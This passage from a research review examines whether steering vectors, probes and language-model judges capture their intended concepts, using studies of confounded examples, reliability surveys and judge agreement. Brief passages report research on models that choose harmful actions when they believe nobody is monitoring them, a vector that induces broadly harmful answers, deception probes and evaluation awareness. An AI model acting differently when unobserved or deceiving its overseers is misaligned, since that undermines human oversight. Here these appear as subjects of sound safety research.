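Yuan and Vlachos assigned items to the success and failure pools at random, and the resulting vector still "repaired" every contradiction. A perfect recovery score is therefore little evidence that a vector has learned the target concept. Random pools usually differ slightly in how often each label occurs. Because the method rescales every vector to a standard length, even a slight imbalance can become a strong push toward one label. A different shuffle could just as easily have favoured "entailment".

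### Results from other models

Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct didn't qualify for Cross-Rule Transfer because its accuracy on the entailment rules was only 45.2% before steering, so Yuan and Vlachos report its results only as a comparison. Qwen's vector pushed its answers toward "entailment", reducing false contradictions from 270 to 129 and raising accuracy to 74.2%. On these items, a bias toward "entailment" looks like better reasoning, which is why the test needs a model with high accuracy before steering. The result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's report that Qwen's vector recovered every contradiction.

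With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the vector seems to have changed the format of the answers. Before steering, the model produced almost no answers that the scoring program could read. Afterwards it scored between 94% and 100% on the three other reasoning tests. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the vector forced the model to write a label in the expected format, and that this label happened to be the right one. That can't be the full explanation, because always writing one label would score about 50% on the test where Llama did, but the DeepSeek model scored 100% there with a mixture of labels. It may already have been able to solve the problems and needed the vector only to put its answers in the right format.

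### Changing what the answer letters mean

Gao and colleagues separated a label from its meaning more directly, by reassigning the letters in the multiple-choice questions mentioned earlier. The questions ask whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They built a vector from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then tested the same vector on questions with a different key. If A means expected in the new key, a vector that learned the judgment "expected" should steer the model towards A, while one that learned the letter C should still steer it towards C.

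Averaged over four models, the vector mostly shifted preference toward the letters from the original key, not toward the intended judgment. With the original key, it shifted preference toward the target answer by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. Under five new keys, it shifted preference toward the old letter by 3.00 to 4.13 and toward the intended judgment by −0.97 to 2.18.

However, when Gao and colleagues also varied the symbols and the order of the options, a Qwen model followed the intended judgment more than the letter. On another set of questions, which asked whether an action was bad, acceptable or good, the average over the four models favoured the judgment under all five new keys. Whether a vector learns the wrong concept from confounded data therefore depends partly on the model and the task.

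Removing the confound may also leave a vector with very little effect on the intended judgment. When Gao and colleagues extracted the vector before the model had processed the answer options, its effect on the old letters fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. Its effect on the intended judgment, which had been only 0.017, fell to 0.007.

### What variety and balance contribute

Variety and balance address different faults. Varied examples reduce the weight of incidental features in the vector. If six of the eight notes mentioned a city, a garden or an office instead of the sea, the weight of the sea would fall from 1 to 0.25, provided the contrast texts never mention it.

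More variety of this kind wouldn't have helped with the contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos used a wide range of names and relations, but every success still ended in "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment". The label therefore had a weight of 1, and ten thousand more items with the same pattern wouldn't change that. If both pools contained the two labels equally often, the label would have a weight of 0, and any difference due to reasoning would remain.

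Balanced pools are hard to obtain when a model almost always gives the same answer. On the test of 16,384 items, Llama made only about 30 errors on entailments and got no contradictions right. Yuan and Vlachos suggest alternatives, such as swapping the labels in the templates or removing the part of the vector that points toward a label, but they don't report results for them. Removing that part could discard some of the intended concept if the label and concept directions overlap.

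A balanced set of examples can still lack variety. A pool of September to December examples could contain every shift equally often and still produce the "adjacent month" vectors, as the researchers' own sets did.

### How far the results apply to style

With months and logical labels, the rival concept is easy to count because each answer is one of a few words, but a style has no such list. Yuan and Vlachos note that their tests don't cover open-ended conversation, where it is less clear which tokens carry the answer. We therefore can't use the drop to 40.4% to predict how often a style vector will go wrong, which would require surveys of many behaviours.

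Multiple-choice tests can also overstate or understate how well a vector steers free-form answers. Gao and colleagues compared how published steering vectors for two Llama-2 models affected both kinds of answer. The vector for refusal greatly raised the preference for refusing when the model chose between A and B, but it didn't increase refusals in free-form answers. The vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, didn't raise the multiple-choice score but clearly increased sycophancy in free-form answers.

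The closest open-ended counterpart to these experiments is the planted-topic test by Xenos and colleagues, in which examples mostly from one topic produced a vector that pointed toward that topic. They also checked which words various vectors would promote if a model converted the vectors directly into tokens. For the concept of programming with dates, the top words for a difference-of-means vector in Qwen3-8B were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". The top results for their own method, which removes variation found in other concepts, were fragments of date-handling code. They chose this case as an illustration, and such lists don't measure what a steered model writes. Still, the words suggest how far a vector can be from its intended concept.

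Variety in the comparison texts also helped. Steering scores rose markedly when Xenos and colleagues added between five and ten other concepts for comparison. Scores peaked at 20 concepts and fell at 50.

Tran and colleagues describe the central difficulty with an author's style as representing the style of an exemplar without copying its content. Content accompanies the style in every exemplar, so it has the same role as the label in the logic task. In their task, the model rewrites a source text that has its own content, so a reader can detect borrowed words or subjects by comparing the result with the source. A person who asks for new writing like the eight notes has no source text to compare.

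Style scores provide less protection. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares steering vectors computed from activations with vectors predicted by a neural network. The two kinds were nearly at right angles but reached similar style accuracy. They might produce the same style in different ways, or one might reproduce an author's sentence length and the other the author's favourite words, with either being enough to pass the classifier. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, just as an average over twelve shifts couldn't distinguish "three months later" from "an adjacent month".

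## Surveys of steering across many behaviours and example sets

The experiments on shifted months and Cross-Rule Transfer each tested a vector against one known rival concept. Other researchers have built vectors for dozens of behaviours and counted how often each one changes the output in the intended direction. These counts give a better estimate of how often steering goes wrong, but less information about which concept a faulty vector carries.

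### Forty behaviours in two models

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) studied how the effect of steering varies between inputs, which earlier work had hidden by reporting averages. It used 40 datasets, most of which consist of multiple-choice questions written by a language model to test for a trait or opinion. For example, a question about short-sightedness offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week.

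To build a vector, Tan and colleagues ran each question through the model twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the trait and once by the letter of the other answer. They then averaged the differences between the activations at those letters. They also shuffled the options so that each letter stood for the trait equally often. These pairs are matched more closely than most exemplars and contrast texts. The two texts in a pair differ only in the final letter, so subject, length and wording cancel out.

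For each question, they subtracted the other answer's logit from the logit of the answer that shows the trait, and measured this gap at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The question's steerability is the slope of the line that best fits the gap against steering strength. If the gap rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range, the steerability is 1. A negative value means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

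Every dataset had some questions with negative steerability, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect. In several datasets, this happened on almost half of the questions, even though the average effect could still be positive. The steerabilities in these datasets often formed two separate clusters. Tan and colleagues found that a question's cluster often depended on which letter, or whether "Yes" or "No", stood for the trait.

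For example, suppose a vector raises the trait's answer by 1 and also raises B relative to A by 1.5. The steerability is then 2.5 when the trait's answer is B and −0.5 when it is A. If the questions are split evenly between the two cases, the average is 1, even though the vector lowers the trait's answer on half of them.

This bias is surprising because the letters were balanced, so on the additive account the letter should have a weight of zero in the vector. Tan and colleagues suggest that the vectors encode spurious features. But a vector's effect also depends on the prompt, so a vector with no letter component could still work better when the answer is B. The favoured letter differed between datasets, so the bias is not a general preference for B. Balancing the examples therefore removes a label from the average, but the label may still influence steering.

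Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues tried other layers for the worst datasets, but none worked better. They suggest that the data may have been poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour as a single direction, or that one human label may cover several behaviours that the model represents separately. In the last case, the vector would be an average of several concepts, none of them the intended one.

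The two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, are old, but steering was difficult on mostly the same datasets in both. The rank correlation between their steerabilities was 0.77, so much of the difficulty comes from the behaviour or its examples rather than from the peculiarities of one model.

### A weak vector or a wrong one

Braun repeated the survey on 36 of these datasets with the Llama model and found that steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions (from 3% to 50%, depending on the dataset). At least two quite different faults could produce this result, so it isn't necessarily the rate at which vectors capture the wrong concept.

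A vector might carry the intended concept too weakly to overcome other influences on the answer. If its effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.43 standard deviations above zero, a third of them will be negative. Or the vector might strongly carry a rival concept that matches the intended one on only two-thirds of the questions. It would then fail on the remaining third, and tuning the strength would not fix this.

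The pattern of failures can help to distinguish a rival concept from noise. If a rival concept is the cause, steering should fail where that concept goes with the other answer, as happened with the letters in some of Tan and colleagues' datasets. In other datasets, letters and "Yes" or "No" explained little of the variation. The remaining variation could be noise or a rival concept that nobody has thought to check.

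The failure rate could also understate the problem, because a rival concept may match the intended one on every test question.

### What reliable vectors have in common

Braun looked for properties of the examples that predict whether a steering vector will work. One was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of texts. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

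Agreement also affects the length of the vector, because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$ and $v$ their mean. If every $d_i$ has the same length $L$, then

$$\text{average of } \frac{d_i \cdot v}{L\,\|v\|} = \frac{v \cdot v}{L\,\|v\|} = \frac{\|v\|}{L}$$

Even in the most steerable datasets, the differences were about twice as long as the vector, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5, or a typical angle of about 60 degrees between a pair's difference and the vector. In the least steerable datasets, the differences were more than four times as long, giving an average cosine below 0.25.

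This suggests how much a vector from only eight pairs could vary. If the pairs are independent and $k$ is the ratio of $L$ to the length of $v$, a vector built from $n$ pairs has a cosine of roughly $1/\sqrt{1 + (k^2 - 1)/n}$ with the vector from unlimited pairs. For $n = 8$, the cosine is 0.85 when $k$ is 2 and 0.59 when $k$ is 4. For $n = 150$ and $k = 4$, it is 0.95, close to what Braun measured. These figures may not apply directly to the eight notes, which are a different kind of text, but another eight notes by the same writer could well give a noticeably different vector.

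The other predictor was how well the vector separated the two sets of activations. Braun measured this by projecting the activations onto the line through the two sets' means and dividing the gap between the means by the typical spread within each set. Behaviours with a larger ratio were easier to steer.

For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two sets overlapped along this line but separated almost completely along directions that a trained classifier chose. However, Braun had only 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a straight boundary can nearly always separate so few points, even with random labels. The separation therefore doesn't show that the model has a clean direction for the behaviour that averaging missed.

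### Seven ways to present the same questions

Braun also built seven vectors for each behaviour from the same questions. Some prompts added an instruction to show or avoid the trait, some added five worked examples, and some ended with the answer already filled in. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no kind of prompt was clearly best, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind were usually hard to steer with the others.

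Braun concludes that the seven vectors approximate the same underlying behaviour and that better training data probably can't fix unreliable steering. The results for individual questions give some reason for doubt, because the correlations between vectors were much more mixed there, and the vector from prompts with five worked examples often worked best on questions where others worked worst. Vectors with the same average success may therefore express different concepts. The seven prompts also reused the same questions, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of more varied questions.

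Adding instructions raised directional agreement, and without filled-in answers, ten pairs gave a nearly stable vector for most datasets. But the vectors were no more reliable. A likely reason is that similar instructions in every pair add a shared difference of their own. The less varied months also agreed more closely without giving a better vector.

The extraction method can also change a vector's side effects. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering Llama-3.1-8B on one kind of hallucination worsened another kind when the vector was a difference of means, but reduced it when the vector was a principal component.

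### Free-form answers and shared side effects

Surveys of free-form answers are more relevant to the eight notes, because multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to writing. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 for a simple prompt to the same model. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for the prompt.

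The public figures are the closest match to "writing like this", since imitating a person requires many features at once. Steered answers also tended to abandon the user's question, and their average relevance fell to 44, about half the level with prompting. A text with a high trait score may therefore show the trait and do little else.

Bas and Novak found no relation between steering success and the distance between positive and negative examples (r = −0.045). This seems to contradict Braun, but Braun divided the distance by the spread of the examples, and a large distance means little if the examples vary just as widely. Bas and Novak also describe their measure both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores. Given this disagreement, predictors found using multiple-choice questions may not work for free-form writing.

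A vector can also change behaviours it was not intended to change. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured this for 67 behaviours in three models in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered toward one behaviour at a time at five strengths and had a language model score every answer for all 67, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 15 and 20 vectors per model did not reliably change the behaviour they targeted. Among the rest, 33% to 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points.

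Some effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector for explaining policies raised the score for taking the initiative by 1.09 points, and a vector for minimal answers lowered the score for using examples by 0.92. A single pattern, running roughly from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in all these effects. In unsteered text, the strongest pattern explained at most 10% of the variation, so the scores don't normally rise and fall together.

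Many of the vectors may therefore contain a general push toward longer or shorter answers. This could help a vector for thorough explanations pass its own test, because longer answers usually explain more. The push can't explain all the side effects, since about half of the significant ones remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern, and answer length accounted for at most 19% of them.

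Some side effects also reflect real overlap between concepts, such as depth of explanation and use of examples. But similarity between the written descriptions of two behaviours barely predicted whether steering one would affect the other. The scores also have limits, since in one researcher's blind check of 15 behaviours, the judge's ranking met the team's standard for agreement on only four.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) found a similar shared direction in a Qwen model that could run code, search the web or ask the user for help. Yap built vectors for five traits from classifiers instead of differences of means. All five mainly affected whether the model acted by itself or asked the user. Even the vector for deference made the model ask less and act more.

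The vector may have captured the concept in the prompts, even though the result looks like steering in the wrong direction. The prompts defined deference as following instructions literally, avoiding challenges and holding back suggestions, but Yap measured it by whether the model asked the user anything. A model that follows instructions literally might well ask fewer questions.

### Vectors from a single example

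*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a post about a 2025 paper by Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan, describes vectors that the researchers trained to make a chosen continuation more or less likely after a single prompt. The vectors' effects on other prompts varied greatly with the training example, even when all other settings were the same.

The post also describes an earlier attempt to steer models that choose a harmful action only when a scenario implies that nobody is monitoring them. Clymer and colleagues built a contrastive vector from prompts on which the models behaved well. Both adding and subtracting it made the models choose the harmful action. Like the principal components that Im and Li tested, the vector therefore didn't represent its intended axis, which ran from harmless to harmful choices. It may instead have disrupted whatever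 kept the models' choices harmless. Testing only addition would have made the vector look successful.

### From one narrow behaviour to many

A vector can also generalise too far. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of insecure code. They averaged the differences between its activations and the original model's on the same prompts, then steered the original model with that average. They tested it on two sets of harmful requests that had little to do with programming. The share of coherent harmful answers rose from zero to 23% on one set and 35% on the other, with increases in all 16 categories tested.

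Someone who chose these examples to mean "writes insecure code" would have got a vector with much broader effects. The examples also fit "harms the user" and "ignores safety training", and the vector's effects are closer to either of those. The tests can't distinguish between these two concepts, because a harmful answer to a harmful request fits both. Vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so the effect depended on the bad behaviour in the examples and not just on their subject. The harmful answers the vector produced also contained less stray code than those of the model trained on the examples. The incidental topic was therefore mostly absent from the vector's effects, unlike in the planted-topic experiment, where it dominated.

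Cao and colleagues cite a contrary result from Korznikov and colleagues (2025), who found that their vectors' effects transferred little between domains. Those vectors were random directions or sparse autoencoder features, so both findings can be true. Neither study averaged the activations of a few exemplars, so it is still unknown how far a vector made from eight notes would generalise.

### What an "evil" vector picks out

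A forum post from July 2026 describes an experiment on what a steering vector represents when it seems to work. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer the same questions once in an evil way and once normally, then built a difference-of-means vector from the answers. When they steered the model with this vector, a language-model judge scored its answers 93 out of 100 for evil.

They then used Hewitt and colleagues' technique to teach the model a new word from the steered answers, and asked it what the word meant. A judge summarised the replies as something like masochistic existential dread, whereas a word trained on the original evil answers kept roughly the intended meaning.

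A model's account of a word it has just learned is weak evidence. In a more useful check, the researchers then prompted the model to write answers that were "dreadful but not evil" and measured how far the answers' activations pointed along the vector. They pointed along it about as strongly as the activations of the steered answers, although the prompted answers scored only 19 for evil. A detector based on this vector can therefore rate text as very evil when it has little evil in it.

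The vector may steer toward a mixture of evil and dread rather than dread alone. That would explain why the steered answers scored high for evil, and why answers that were "evil but not dreadful" aligned with the vector only slightly less than the dreadful ones. The findings for other traits were less clear. A vector for sycophancy seemed to represent warmth, but answers written to be warm without being sycophantic still scored 55 for sycophancy, down from 89.

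The mixture may come from the original examples. One reader of the post remarked that the texts behind the "evil" vector sounded dramatic, more like a film villain than an evil person. If so, the examples were gloomy and theatrical as well as evil, much as the sea accompanies understatement in the eight notes. Testing the vector on text that is theatrical but cheerful would show whether it responds to dread in particular or to any dramatic writing.

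## Studies of which concept an evaluator measures

Two evaluators of the same target can measure different concepts, as the judge and the vector-based detector did in the "evil" experiment. When only the examples define the target, they don't determine which concept the evaluator measures any more than they determine which concept the vector represents.

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to recognise "writing like this" from the activations of the eight notes and eight generic texts. With only 16 texts and several thousand dimensions, the classifier will almost certainly sort its training texts perfectly, whether it has learned to detect the understatement, the sea or a chance difference between the two sets. Only its scores on new texts depend on which concept it learned. A judge that reads the notes in its prompt also has to generalise from them, as the experiments with ambiguous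 examples showed.

### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a classifier can perform without learning its target concept. They used images, where annotators can mark exactly which objects are present. Their classifiers were linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a network's activations and give a positive result if the sum exceeds a threshold. The network was ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and the targets were 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. They trained a probe for each kind on 50 images that contained it and 50 that didn't. For each of the 148 kinds, a linear probe could perfectly separate the training images.

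They then trained a false-positive probe for each object, without any images of that object. For horses, the procedure works like this:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train the false-positive probe with these 50 images as the positive examples and the original 50 horseless images as the negative ones.
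4. Test both probes on the same 200 new images, half of which contain horses.

Averaged over the 148 objects, the ordinary probes were right on 81% of the test images and the false-positive probes on 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two probes for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

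The images collected in step 2 contain whatever the ordinary probe responds to besides horses, such as grass. A probe trained on them can learn to detect grass, which also predicts horses in new photographs because horses are usually in fields. Suppose that 80 of the 100 test images with horses show grass, and 20 of the 100 without horses do too. A perfect grass detector then identifies horses with 80% accuracy. So does a probe that detects horses rather than grass, but misses 20 of them and raises 20 false alarms. Accuracy can't distinguish the two probes as long as horses and grass go together in the test images as they did in training.

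To break this link, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random pictures that didn't contain the object. Accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.55 for ordinary probes and from 0.80 to 0.54 for probes made from a difference of means. Probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 0.63 to 0.59 on the same images, so the loss of the original background probably explains most of the larger drops, though the unnatural look of the edited images could explain part of them.

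The false-positive probes may have learned more than background, because a donkey that the ordinary probe misclassifies as a horse shares many of a horse's features. The cosine of 0.62 is also somewhat inflated, since both probes used the same 50 negative images. The ordinary probes also partly captured their targets. When the researchers tested small changes to ResNet50's activations along the direction for dogs, the predicted probability rose about 70% of the time for dog breeds and about half the time for most other classes. An ordinary probe therefore seems to measure a mixture of the object and its usual surroundings.

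Two other findings apply to steering. Difference-of-means probes responded to almost the same image features as trained classifiers. A classifier trained on the same exemplars used to build a steering vector may well have the same error as the vector. Adding examples improved the trained classifiers but not the difference-of-means probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since a single exception hardly changes a mean.

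### Honesty and deception probes

Probes that detect lying in language models can have the same fault. One way to get training data is to instruct a model to deceive, but these examples fit both "the model is deceiving someone" and "someone told the model to deceive". *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares instructed deception with spontaneous deception, where the model deceives without being asked. Probes that learned to classify types of deception from instructed examples did no better than chance on spontaneous ones, but the best probes trained on spontaneous deception were almost perfect on instructed deception.

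The instruction could explain this asymmetry. A probe trained on instructed examples can rely on traces of the instruction, which are absent from spontaneous deception. A probe trained on spontaneous examples has to rely on something else, which is apparently present in both settings. The directions for the two kinds of deception also became more similar after the researchers removed the component that distinguished the settings. However, classifying types of deception is harder than detecting whether there is any, so the chance-level result may overstate how badly a simple detector would fail.

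*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception on cases where a model plays a character whose claims contradict the facts. These cases separate falsehood from deceit, because a character can say false things without the model trying to mislead the user. The paper treats the test mainly as a comparison of the probes' training data. It notes that some probes called deception detectors by their developers were effectively trained on examples of lying. People can also deceive by saying something true, so a probe's name is a poor guide to the concept it measures.

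*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that its probes detect intent instead of particular content. It trains them on statements such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", which the model gives once as an honest person and once as a deceptive one. The statement is the same both times, so its content cancels out. This rules out the topic as a rival concept, but the two prompts still contain different instructions, so the probes may be detecting that the model was told to be deceptive.

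### Two scoring prompts for one judge

A judge that works from a written description avoids some of these problems, but its measured concept then depends on the description. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether models show that they know someone is testing them. They had GPT-5.4 score 30,000 responses with each of two prompts:

- A detailed prompt used a scale from 0 to 3 and defined every score. It told the judge to ignore ordinary careful reasoning unless the text linked it to being tested or watched, and to choose the lower score when unsure.
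- A short prompt asked how strongly the response showed "awareness of being tested/observed", from 0 to 100, and defined only the two ends of the scale.

For versions of the open Olmo3 models trained further after the base stage, 57% to 67% of responses scored above zero with the short prompt, but only 3% to 6% did with the detailed prompt.

Heidari and colleagues read 80 responses that scored 0 with the detailed prompt and at least 75 with the short one. Only four explicitly mentioned testing. In one of the others, which scored 95 with the short prompt, a model playing a supermarket manager worked out how to explain the shop's closure the way its boss wanted, without mentioning money. The short prompt seems to have measured something closer to "reasons about its role or instructions".

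The two prompts also disagreed when they produced similar totals. To measure agreement beyond chance, researchers use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For Qwen3-8B, 3.1% of the responses scored above zero with the short prompt and 5.4% with the detailed one. The two prompts gave the same result on whether the score was above zero for 92.3% of responses. But nearly every score is zero, so two unrelated raters with those rates would agree on 91.8%, and kappa is only 0.06. These figures imply that about 160 of the 3,000 responses scored above zero with the detailed prompt and about 90 with the short one, but only about a dozen did with both. Across all ten versions of the models, kappa never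 exceeded 0.09.

The prompts differed in several ways, including the scale and the advice for uncertain cases, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. Heidari and colleagues also had no human ratings. They scored steered outputs only with the detailed prompt, so the size of their steering effect might be quite different with the short one.

Their steering vector is a third measure of the same supposed concept. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts, each with one version that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user. As a detector, it distinguished benchmark questions from real users' questions better than chance at the best layer in all six models they examined. But its scores hardly predicted the judge's, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model, about the same as for random directions.

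Steering toward the test side of the vector still raised the judge's average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the models where it worked as expected, so a vector can raise an evaluator's score even when the two barely agree on which responses show the concept. Another possible explanation for the weak correlation is that the judge gave 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's unsteered responses, which left little variation to predict.

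### Judges compared with people

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared a judge's scores with their own on outputs from several methods of control, including steering. They scored 1,200 passages 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, without knowing which method had produced each passage, and gave the judge the same instructions. The kappa below gives more weight to a two-point difference than to a one-point difference.

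| Criterion | Kappa | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target concept is present | 0.78 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Text is fluent | 0.62 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Text follows the instruction | 0.46 | 817 | 326 | 45 |

Agreement about the concept was nearly as high as the human raters' agreement with one another, which averaged 0.82 across the criteria on a separate set of 30 passages. But the concepts had names, such as "carrot", and it is usually easy to tell whether a passage is about carrots.

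The low figure for following instructions came mostly from 176 passages that people scored 1 and the judge scored 2. In a typical case, the instruction was "Explain a belief" and the passage explained what beliefs are in general. The judge accepted this as an explanation, while the people apparently expected a particular belief. Both had the same written criterion but read it differently, so a description can also leave the concept open, though probably less so than eight exemplars do.

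People and a judge disagree more about cases at the edge of a concept. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models propose counterexamples to definitions of ordinary concepts such as "friend", "game" and "to lie". Five people trained in philosophy and a judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then decided whether 60 of these counterexamples were valid. The judge accepted 60% of them, and the people accepted 32% on average. The judge disagreed with 108 of the people's 300 individual decisions, and in 96 of these it accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

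One proposed counterexample concerned children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game, so excluding it from the definition is not a mistake. The judge accepted the counterexample, partly on the grounds that developmental psychologists count such play as a game. Opus, the judge, had also written the counterexamples, so some of the difference could be a preference for its own work.

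Kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 between the judge and individual people, and from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, even though it accepted nearly twice as many cases as they did. A judge can thus have a kappa similar to that between people and still be consistently biased in one direction. In a steering experiment, a judge biased toward acceptance would accept many borderline outputs that most people would reject.

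*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the AxBench judge. Five people each scored 30 steered outputs, and their scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's. This justifies using the judge in place of one of those people, but a correlation of 0.58 means that the judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in a person's scores.

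The human raters in these comparisons worked from a definition or a written criterion, as the judges did, and none had chosen a set of examples without being able to describe the target. Their ratings are evidence about how people usually understand that wording, and the person who picked the eight notes might disagree with all of them.

### Agreement and shared bias

Other studies found that judges agree closely. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictional characters with two unrelated traits, such as a love of owls and a love of acacia trees. They then trained the models to express one trait and checked whether the other appeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the responses, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 later judged the same 4,800 responses. None of the three detected the second trait in models that had not been trained on the documents.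 In models that had, Gemini detected it in 23% to 93% of responses, and the other two in 25% to 93%.

The result is some evidence that judges apply narrow written criteria similarly. One criterion, "The response identifies an acacia tree as the respondent's favorite tree", leaves little room for interpretation. Another, whether an explanation was friendly and "rubber-duck-like", is closer to a judgment of style, but the judges still gave comparable rates. However, unless the rates are close to 0% or 100%, judges can give the same rate while approving different responses, as happened with the two prompts for Qwen3-8B.

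Showing a judge examples can also help. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked a model to answer ten questions in four languages at five levels of quality, then had a judge score the answers. The judge's scores matched the intended levels better when its prompt included a few other answers, and best when it included eight. These examples were unscored, so they probably helped by showing the judge how good or bad an answer could be. The judge also had written criteria, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge can work out an unstated concept from eight texts.

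The "correct" scores in that experiment were the levels at which the writing model was told to write, and no person checked them. That model and the judge both came from Cohere and received similar criteria. They could have agreed because the judge scored accurately or because both models had the same idea of a good answer.

Agreement and disagreement between judges aren't equally informative. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on texts about which the chooser has a firm opinion. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the shares of texts that each judge gets wrong, and $d$ the share on which the judges differ. Whenever they differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so

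$$e_1 + e_2 \ge d$$

For one version of Olmo3, the two scoring prompts disagreed about whether the score should be above zero on 63.4% of responses. At least one of the prompts must therefore be wrong on at least 31.7% of responses, whatever the right standard is. But if two judges never disagree, $d$ is 0 and the inequality allows any error rate. For example, two judges that both respond to short sentences would agree on every text, including those the chooser would reject.

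Judges from different companies may still share a bias, as Claude and Gemini seemed to in the psychology experiments, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same text. Agreement is better evidence when the judges get the concept from different sources, such as the eight notes for one and the chooser's verdicts on other texts for another, because they are then less likely to make the same mistake.

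### Five combinations of the three concepts

The intended, steered and measured concepts can combine in five ways. All three can be the same, any two can match while the third differs, or all three can differ. The table gives an example of each combination. In each example, the person who chose the eight notes has understated loss in mind, the model writes about everyday subjects such as parking and lunch, and its outputs show only the feature that the vector adds.

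| Concepts that match | Vector produces | Evaluator measures | Score | Chooser's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Understated loss | Understated loss | High | Accepts |
| Intended and steered | Understated loss | The sea | Low | Accepts |
| Intended and measured | Short sentences | Understated loss | Low | Rejects |
| Steered and measured | Short sentences | Short sentences | High | Rejects |
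| None | The sea | Short sentences | Low | Rejects |

A low score has three possible causes, and in one of them the vector did what the person wanted. A high score is more dangerous because the researcher has less reason to look for a problem. If the vector and the evaluator share a wrong concept, the score is as high as when both match the concept the person intended, and raising the steering strength may raise it further.

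How much a high score is worth depends on whether the vector and the evaluator could easily have made different mistakes. Suppose each has a 1/2 chance of capturing understatement and a 1/6 chance of capturing each of the other three features. If their errors are independent, both capture understatement with probability 1/4, and both capture the same wrong feature with probability 3 × (1/6)², or 1/12. A high score then means that the vector is right with probability

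$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = \frac{3}{4}$$

Suppose instead that the researcher trains the evaluator on the same notes and contrast texts, and that it always captures the same feature as the vector. Every score is then high, so the test leaves the probability that the vector is right at 1/2. Real cases probably fall between these two cases. The image experiments suggest that a difference of means and a classifier trained on the same examples are closer to the second.

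The concepts may also overlap more than they do in the table. A vector built against generic texts may carry all four features of the notes. Its outputs would then score high with an evaluator that measured any one of them. The chooser might also accept these outputs because they understate a loss, and only later notice that every text is about the sea.

Researchers often try many layers, strengths and contrast sets and keep the vector with the best score. This selection makes a faulty evaluator more harmful. If the evaluator measures how short the sentences are, researchers will favour a vector that produces short sentences over one that produces understated loss.

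## Choosing test inputs that separate the candidate concepts

To find out whether a vector or an evaluator has the wrong concept, a researcher needs inputs on which that concept and the intended one give different verdicts. The margin in the month study, the Cross-Rule Transfer test by Yuan and Vlachos and the h-accuracy of Si and colleagues all compare two rules on inputs where they disagree. In those studies, the researchers could state the intended rule. The person who chose the eight notes can't, so their verdicts on new texts have to take its place. The procedure has five steps:

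1. List the candidate concepts, including features that the exemplars may share by accident.
2. Find or write separating inputs for them.
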